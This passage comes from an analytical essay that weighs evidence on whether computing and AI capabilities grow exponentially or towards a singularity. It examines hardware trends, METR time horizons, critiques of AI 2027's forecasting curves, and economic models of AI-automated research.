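Moore could have made the same mistake in 1965. Magee fitted a logistic curve to Moore's original data on components per chip and got a ceiling below 10,000, but chips had about a billion components by 2008. Both failures show that fitting a curve to data from well below a ceiling is a poor way to find it, but they don't show that no ceiling exists.

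### What has slowed, what has held and what money explains

We can test whether doubling times are still shrinking using data from the years since Nagy and colleagues published their study. If they were, hardware should be improving faster now, in percentage terms, than it was around 2000, but most of it isn't.

Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, note that Kurzweil had used an industry roadmap in his 2005 book to project the trend to 2016. Manufacturers responded to the slowdown by putting several processors on each chip, so the number of transistors per chip kept rising. Extra processors help only with work that can be split into parallel parts, and this limit is one of the bottlenecks Thorstad had in mind.

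Transistor counts have best sustained their exponential growth. The figures Thorstad cites imply that they doubled about every two years from 1972 to 2022, when the largest count was 114 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell, from 2024, has 208 billion. But both the 2022 and 2024 chips join two pieces of silicon in one package, so part of the increase comes from using more silicon.

Progress in main memory has slowed a lot. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote textbook figures showing that the capacity of a memory chip doubled every eighteen months for two decades, then every two years from 1998, and only once between 2006 and 2010. In 2026 memory cost more than it had the year before, as AI data centres competed for supplies.

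The price of disk storage fell exponentially for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices then stayed fairly flat for a few years. The largest drives held 4 terabytes in 2011 and 36 terabytes in early 2025, so capacity doubled about every four years.

Progress in fibre has also slowed, though less obviously. The MAREA cable across the Atlantic, completed in 2017, had a design capacity of 160 terabits a second over eight pairs of fibres. Anjana, a newer Atlantic cable, carries 480 terabits a second over twenty-four pairs, so the tripling in capacity came entirely from adding fibres.

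Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys from AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. There was almost no growth until mid-2024, then a rough doubling as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also growth of about 49% a year. The physics laboratories' doubling time was shorter, at 1.3 years, though their report couldn't rule out a marked slowdown from about 2010. The measures differ, so this comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that doubling times are still falling towards zero.

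Total AI computing power is growing much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is multiplying by 2.5 each year. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold rose about 40-fold. Measured in doublings, higher spending contributed three times as much to this growth as better performance per dollar.

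Earlier growth, by contrast, came mainly from technical progress. *How much of the global information and communication explosion* finds that from 1986 to 2007, technical progress contributed two to six times as much to the world's information capacity as additional devices did. That study counted devices, while Epoch AI counts dollars, but the contrast is large enough to hold despite the different measures.

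If spending on AI chips stopped rising, new capacity would grow by about 49% a year instead of 150%. The computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year while the cost of training grows 3.5-fold, so computing power per dollar grows about 1.4-fold. Rising spending can therefore make a chart of total computing power look explosive even when the technology improves by a steady percentage each year.

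Even total sales of computing power aren't accelerating in percentage terms. Epoch AI found that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Raw computing power doesn't reflect some improvements, though. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Whether a chain of S-curves can sustain an exponential

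People who expect exponential growth to continue often accept that each technology levels off. They argue that a new one then takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and that the successive S-shaped curves add up to an exponential.

A series of S-curves, one for each new technology, can add up to exponential growth. If each technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, and a new one takes over every seven years, performance grows by an average of 39% a year. If the interval halves each time, all the remaining technologies arrive within fourteen years and performance becomes infinite. If the interval stays at seven years but each multiple is the square root of the one before (10, 3.2, 1.8 and so on), performance never exceeds 100 times its starting level. Since S-curves can also add up to a singularity or a permanent ceiling, anyone who uses them to argue for exponential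 growth has to explain why the intervals and multiples should stay constant.

The historical record includes many chains with roughly the right spacing. Magee counted more than forty long series with an exponential trend, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year. Only Moore's law came with a famous prediction, so he doubts the popular theory that it held because chipmakers treated it as a target. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) goes further and treats most S-curves as short stretches of a noisy exponential. But its evidence comes from record-only series, which are poor at showing that a trend has stopped.

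Improvement can also level off for reasons other than a physical limit. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part I* studied disk-drive components and found that improvement followed S-curves, but that it flattened at different points in different firms. If the limit had been physical, firms using the same technology should have reached it at about the same point. Some firms may have stopped improving a component because they had decided to invest in its successor.

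Research spending doesn't explain the different rates of improvement either. By Magee's figures, annual research spending on integrated circuits rose from $125 million in 1965 to $28 billion in 2004, while their performance improved about ten-million-fold. Spending on turbines rose from $150 million to $9 billion, while their performance improved roughly tenfold. Magee suspects that the nature of the technology matters more. Many electronic parts keep working when engineers make them smaller, whereas a turbine improves partly by getting bigger, and there are limits to how big engineers can build one.

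Particle accelerators had one of the most impressive chains of successive technologies outside computing. *Big and Small* (2010) describes how each type of accelerator reached a ceiling and was replaced by another, while the highest energy rose by a factor of ten billion in sixty years. That is a doubling about every 1.8 years, similar to Moore's law. The Large Hadron Collider then took the record. It began high-energy collisions in 2010 and has since roughly doubled their energy, whereas the old trend would have raised it several hundredfold by now. Physicists have designs for more powerful machines, but the next one would cost many billions of dollars, and no government or group of governments has yet agreed to build it.

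## Curves fitted to the capabilities of AI systems

Test scores are a better measure of an AI system's capabilities than the price of computing power, but most tests have a maximum score. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, designed a measure without a maximum. Analysts have since used it to argue that capabilities are growing at a steady exponential rate, that they will soon level off, or that they will reach a singularity within months.

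### How METR's time horizon works

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where a task's length is how long a skilled person needs to do it. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed the measure with colleagues at METR. The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits the curve

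p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the horizon.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when it came out in August 2025. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

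According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), horizons grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Ziegler and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After revising its tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period and 131 days since 2023. The old tasks had given 165 days since 2023, so the 131-day figure partly reflects the choice of tasks, but recent growth was faster than the long-run average on both sets. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement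 learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that such tasks are unrealistic and that the human timings come from a small, biased sample. METR thinks its timings are probably too long, because the people it hired didn't know the projects as an employee would. If every timing were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would be unaffected, so the trend would be misleading only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task.

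### Why the longest horizons are hard to measure

Success falls only gradually as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.6. On such a shallow curve, raising the success rate on five-hour tasks from 50% to 55% would lengthen the horizon by about 40%, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimated horizon substantially.

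The problem gets worse when a model solves most of the hardest tasks, because METR then has few failures to estimate an upper limit from. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks, and it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

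Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same tasks would still challenge the models if METR required 80% or 95% success. Raising the threshold would help, but to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities kept growing exponentially. Models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

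Even with a perfect set of tasks, the horizon could have a finite-time singularity without a technological singularity taking place. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its 50% horizon is then 69 hours. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the horizon is about 690 hours, and if it falls to zero, the horizon is infinite. That model would be perfectly reliable on tasks of this kind but, as Ord notes, it could still be bad at learning from a few examples, learning continually as it works, or having original ideas. Another system could be far more capable, solving much harder problems with much less computing power. A long horizon also would not necessarily shorten the generation time, since it measures the length of a task and not the speed of the work.

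### A hyperbola, an exponential and a sigmoid

In August 2025, just after METR measured GPT-5, one analyst fitted the horizons with the formula

H = C / (t* − t)^q

where H is the horizon and t* is the singular date. With q = 1 this is a simple hyperbola. A larger q puts the singularity later and makes the curve before it look more like an exponential. As q went from 1 to 5, the singular date moved from 6 November 2025 to 6 May 2026, 15 November 2026, 29 May 2027 and 11 December 2027. The hyperbolas appeared to fit much better than an exponential.

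A second analyst reran the code and found that it fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. Missing GPT-5's horizon by half an hour matters far more than missing an early model's few seconds by a factor of ten when a curve is fitted to the horizons, but less when it is fitted to their logarithms. The code then scored both kinds of curve on the horizons themselves, which favoured the hyperbolas. When the second analyst fitted both in the same way, the exponential fitted better on either scale. Its squared error on the horizons themselves was about half that of the hyperbola with q = 2. The first analyst accepted the correction. METR had also found that the exponential fitted better, using models up to March 2025.

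Later models provide a fairer test because neither analyst could have fitted a curve to them. The table compares the models' measured horizons, in hours, with the values that the second analyst's exponential and two of the hyperbolas give for each release date. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the measured horizons.

| Model | Measured | Exponential | Hyperbola infinite in November 2026 | Hyperbola infinite in May 2027 |
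|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 | 5.6 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | at least 16 | 7.7 | 21 | 14 |

The exponential was too low every time, and both hyperbolas came closer, even though they had fitted the earlier data worse. But this is weak support for a singularity. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes every value in its row. METR's revised tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours, which accounts for some of the gap. An exponential that starts from those 3 hours and grows tenfold a year, the pace in *METR Time Horizons*, gives 9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 for Claude Mythos Preview. So a single speed-up around 2024 fits the later models about as well as a curve that becomes infinite.

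Three of the five singular dates have now passed, the most recent five days before METR's November update reported continued exponential growth. The hyperbola that becomes infinite in May 2027 implies a horizon of about 330 hours by late November 2026, while the tenfold exponential implies about 58. A gap that wide should be detectable even with noisy measurements, provided the tasks are long enough.

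At the other extreme, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid (logistic) curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. The fit put the inflection, where growth stops speeding up, at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. GPT-5 stood at 2 hours 17 minutes two months after that date, so the ceiling must have been below about four and a half hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 above that level, and in the week the paper came out METR published a figure of about 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2, which it later corrected to 5.9.

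The sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Here too, METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while the scoring used the horizons themselves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair, and offer the sigmoid as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

They also propose a mechanistic model in which a system's basic ability is multiplied by its ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train explicitly with o1. Each ability follows its own S-curve. In the fit, the first curve's inflection falls in November 2024 and the second's in June 2026, after which progress should level off unless there is another breakthrough. The researchers prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then by a falling percentage, and finally stops growing. This model stayed close to METR's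 exponential until July 2026, so the AI systems that refuted the simple sigmoid did not refute it. METR's November update counts against it, but a new technique could have postponed the plateau, as the theory allows.

### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, brought a similar hyperbola to a much larger audience. One of the models behind it forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The model assigned about 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. This curve follows the formula above with a q of about 6.6.

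The most detailed criticism came from the computational physicist titotal in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The singular date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on today's horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Even if the horizon started at one nanosecond and had to reach a trillion years, it would get there before the end of 2029. When one reader changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

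To show how little the data constrain the forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves were almost indistinguishable over the measured range, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The forecasters had some reasons for expecting acceleration. They thought that moving from one-week to one-year tasks might take about half as much improvement as moving from one-hour to one-week tasks, because long projects require few skills that a week's work doesn't. According to the critique, this may not hold for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of year-long projects. The forecasters also argued that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, so this was a reason against expecting acceleration,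 and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove it. The forecasters also suggested that superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon, but they doubted this themselves, since any tendency to fail more often on longer tasks would keep the horizon finite.

The model's other main curve, labelled "exponential", accelerated too, because the simulation assumed that better AI would speed up research. Applied to past years, that assumption implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. But one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

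Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared, accepted several of its points and disputed others about method. The forecasters mainly defended themselves by saying they preferred a second model, which started with the date AI would reach expert level on a research benchmark and added time for the remaining obstacles. According to the critique, the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the curve fitted to that benchmark.

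Lifland's 2025 revision treated the 10% as uncertain, let the acceleration start later, and delayed his median date for a superhuman coder by about two years, to 2030 in his preferred model. It also raised the probability of eventual superexponential growth to about 90%, and titotal could find no justification for this change. The revision removed some of the false precision but did not supply the missing evidence for this particular curve.

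Results since then are mixed. Starting from April 2025, the original superexponential curve gives an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.5, almost twice METR's figure of 27 minutes. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario had predicted. But thezvi judges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI is speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The forecasters may have been too optimistic about messy, real-world tasks but right about research, where even an unreliable assistant can be useful.

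### Counting systems and papers

Some forecasts count the field's output instead of measuring capability. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) counted famous AI systems since 1950 and AI papers since 2008 in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* AI has been through two slumps, so they modelled its history as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of progress. They estimated that the current wave was moving fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental innovation. They concluded that a singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

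The equation largely determines that conclusion. Any sum of a fixed number of logistic curves eventually levels off, whatever the data, and the model contains no way for one wave to cause the next. The supposed peak also comes just after the data end, in 2023, where a logistic fit is least reliable. And the number of notable systems could level off while each one became far more capable than the last. METR's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours in the fourteen months from the end of 2024, after the estimated peak.

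*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, by the programmer Cam Pedersen, is a half-serious attempt from early 2026 to date the singularity to the millisecond. It fits hyperbolas to five measures: scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU, the amount of AI output a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of papers mentioning "emergent" behaviour.

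The method included a sensible safeguard. If a series curves towards a date, a hyperbola should fit best with a singularity at that date and worse with a later one. If the series is a straight line, the fit keeps improving as the singularity is moved later. Only the series for papers passed this test, and it put the singularity on a Tuesday in 2034. Three of the MMLU scores turned out to be wrong, but correcting them didn't change the date, because it depended only on the papers.

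Pedersen concluded that machines were improving steadily while people's excitement was accelerating. The claim about excitement is at least true of the paper count, but the claim about steady improvement depends on how the exercise measured the machines. MMLU has a maximum score, the code series had only two points, and AI output per dollar was on a logarithmic scale, which makes exponential growth look like a straight line.

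### An index built from many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, so it depends less on one kind of task than the time horizon does. A statistical model uses the scores of many AI models on overlapping sets of benchmarks to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability. Old and new models can then be compared on one scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Unlike a benchmark score, this scale has no maximum.

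Anthropic uses its own version of the index. In an investigation covered in a later section, METR found that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* thezvi notes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. Adding unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more likely. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

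The finding also assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so we can say which of two models is better but not by how much. If an index rises by 10 points one year and 19 the next, progress has nearly doubled in points. But if each of the second year's points represents half as much improvement, the pace has barely changed.

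Even among standard scales, the same progress can speed up on one and slow down on another. On this kind of index, a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of solving a typical benchmark question by a fixed amount. Suppose the odds double in the first year and then, with the index rising 1.9 times as fast, multiply by 3.7 in the second. On a test where the score started at 50%, it would rise to 67% and then 88%, so the yearly gain would grow from 17 percentage points to 21. On a test where the score started at 80%, it would rise to 89% and then 97%, so the yearly gain would shrink from 9 percentage points to 8.

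METR's horizon has a more meaningful unit, hours of human work, but multiplying a task's length by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a constant increase. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose as tasks got longer. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

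The easy stretch does not explain the recent acceleration, because horizons grew more slowly there than they did later. From GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes, mostly within that stretch, the horizon doubled about every six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, where each doubling was harder, it doubled about every three and a half months. Even at the bottom of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 hours, the doubling time was under five months. The acceleration since 2024 therefore looks larger on Fithian's scale than on METR's chart.

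## Economic models of research done by machines

In the standard economic model of research, progress settles into steady exponential growth when people do the research, but the model can produce a finite-time singularity when machines do it.

### Why economists expect steady growth

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed the equation that most of this work starts from:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

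Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52% instead of 100%. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time technology doubles, the percentage growth that a given number of researchers can produce falls by 29%.

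Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, g:

g = δ·L^λ / A^β

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λn and the bottom at βg, so g stops changing when these are equal, which happens at

g = λn/β

If technology grows at any other rate, its growth moves back toward this one. Faster growth makes the denominator of the fraction grow faster than the numerator, which slows growth down, and the reverse happens when growth is slower. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 and 3% more researchers every year, technology eventually grows by 2.4% a year.

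This is a much better argument for Shestakova's steady phase than an electrical circuit, but in it technology grows at a constant percentage rate, and only while the number of researchers keeps growing. If the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage rate falls towards zero. If β is also exactly 1, technology improves by the same amount every year, which is the constant speed Shestakova had in mind.

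The formula also takes n from outside the model. Ord notes that Jones himself thought technology had helped increase the population and, with it, the supply of researchers. In Kremer's theory of early history, that link was strong enough to make growth hyperbolic, until people stopped having more children as they grew richer. The steady phase therefore depends on technology not adding to the supply of researchers too readily.

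### What changes when technology supplies the researchers

Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, and let A measure how efficiently it uses computing power. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so the supply of research labour is L = C·A, where C is the available computing power. Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the power law again, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. When λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth has a finite-time singularity. This requires the extra research from extra machine labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The two cases below use λ = 0.6.

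| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of A | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.11 times |
| Total time for all doublings | about 15 times the first | infinite |
| Time to improve a thousandfold, if the first doubling takes a year | 7.5 years | 17 years |

A modest change in β determines whether there is a singularity, but changes the time needed for a thousandfold improvement by a factor of only about two. Ord's correction for generation time would also remove the infinity from the first case.

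Even the second case could begin with a burst of progress. If AI supplies ten times as much research labour as the human staff did on the day it takes over research, then with λ = 0.6 progress becomes four times as fast. Growth then slows, but A has to improve ten-thousandfold before the percentage growth rate falls back to its level before the takeover. If technology had been doubling every year, that improvement would take about seven years instead of thirteen. So even if growth eventually dies away, as the theory predicts, it could still change AI enormously first, provided it doesn't reach a ceiling.

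Ord points out that A measures efficiency in this model, so the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks the model may understate what could happen, since machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The parameters λ and β are hard to measure separately, but a singularity depends only on whether λ/β, the returns to research, is above 1. In the steady phase, g = λn/β, so a simple estimate of the returns is the growth rate of technology (g) divided by the growth rate of research effort (n). If both have been tripling every year, the returns are 1.

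*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found falling research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms it examined. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The chip figures still imply high returns to research, although people often cite the fall in productivity as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Over roughly four decades, research effort doubled just over four times and chip density doubled about twenty times, so the returns were close to five doublings of density per doubling of effort. Even if ideas get much harder to find, returns can still be high enough for a singularity if the technology being improved also supplies the researchers.

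The returns for software seem to be lower. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied the open-source chess program Stockfish, which needed less and less computing power to play at a given level between 2013 and 2024. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares their result with later ones by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds a new estimate for AI.

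| Estimate | Kind of software | Returns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

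Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, but only one of the ranges is entirely above 1. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation might affect the economy, uses 1.25 as a typical value and allows the equivalent of β to vary by about a factor of ten. With its λ of 0.4, the returns could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.

The growth of research effort is uncertain because researchers have to decide what to count. For chess, Erdil and colleagues explain, research effort could include only the few people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower group usually grows faster when a field is young, which makes the returns to research effort look lower. Growth in the computing power used for experiments may also have contributed to progress. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research effort explained the data significantly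 better than assuming that effort made no difference.

The growth of technology is just as uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of how fast AI algorithms have become more efficient, from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to tenfold a year for the whole model development process. Tadepalli assumes that research effort grows about 2.4-fold a year, based mainly on staff numbers at AI companies. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives returns of about 0.5 for the lowest estimate and 2.7 for the highest. These estimates are too rough to show which of the two columns in the earlier table is closer to reality.

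### When people still do some of the work

Setting L = C·A assumes that enough copies of an AI can replace any researcher, but more copies don't help with a task that none of them can do. Tadepalli objects that the assumption implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed growth when some essential tasks are hard to automate. As machines get better at everything else, the remaining tasks take up a growing share of the effort and eventually limit how fast growth can be. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is why Aghion and his co-authors stress full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

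The bottleneck is tighter when extra output on one research task does less to make up for a shortage on another. Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks with unlimited labour and people concentrate on the remaining tenth. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, Thorstad's limit applies and research capacity rises at most tenfold. With the limited substitution in Tadepalli's main calculation, it can rise about 370-fold. So there might still be a great deal of growth before a bottleneck stopped it.

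Tadepalli also shows that growth can become explosive without full automation if the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough. For this to happen, AI has to learn new research tasks quickly, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. It also has to become more efficient, because each newly automated task otherwise leaves fewer chips for the rest.

For the first kind of progress, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Excluding horizon growth from extra computing power, Tadepalli finds that AI is learning tasks about three and a half times as fast as an explosion requires. Efficiency, with returns of 1.07, barely meets its condition. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs over plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49%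 of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli notes that this figure is not a probability, because it depends on the chosen ranges. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure, since knowing the growth of efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

I trust the figure for learning tasks less than its size suggests. METR chose its tasks to test AI, so they may not match the length of tasks in a real laboratory. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, though that would still be fast enough if the other inputs stayed the same. The more serious problem is the assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. METR found that models did worse at work that needs judgement, and some of that work is short.

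Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI adds to research. They multiply the returns to research by the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms and the gain in research effort from more capable AI. If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without more people or chips. They assume the returns are 1. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive for the product to reach 1.

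Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point, based on reports from engineers at Anthropic that AI made them four times as productive after the index had risen 16 points. They think the engineers probably overestimated the effect, and conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, though the feedback loop seems to be getting stronger.

That conclusion could easily change. If algorithms have been getting ten times as efficient each year rather than three times, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. That estimate is also an average over the whole period, and if the entire fourfold improvement had come with the last eight points, the recent gain would be about 19% a point. But if the engineers were only twice as productive, rather than four times, the average would be 4%.

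Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process needed almost no computing power, overall efficiency would have roughly doubled, and progress would then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They think these are likely because AI is better at improving some parts of training than others, especially those where it can easily check the results.

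### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If machines multiply the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, the new researchers may have to wait to run their experiments, or they may think harder and design better experiments, so that they need fewer of them.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power and firms respond by using 2% more computing power per worker, the elasticity is 2. The table shows how much more research gets done when labour increases but the computing power for experiments does not, assuming the two start out equally important.

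| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the research | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the condition for a singularity depends on this elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If it is exactly 1, only part of the extra labour counts. When labour and computing power are equally important, λ must be more than twice β, so λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 no longer produce a singularity. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and a singularity occurs only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers could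 then have caused an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then measured experiments by how many training runs the size of a leading model a company could afford. Leading models grew so quickly that the cost of one such run rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as if they couldn't do without large experiments. The second estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

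The same 27 records put the elasticity at the top or the bottom of the table, depending on whether researchers need large experiments or can learn enough from small ones, and the data don't show which is true. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company spent on training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that fraction changed. The bottleneck would also ease if machines learned to predict the results of large runs from smaller and smaller ones.

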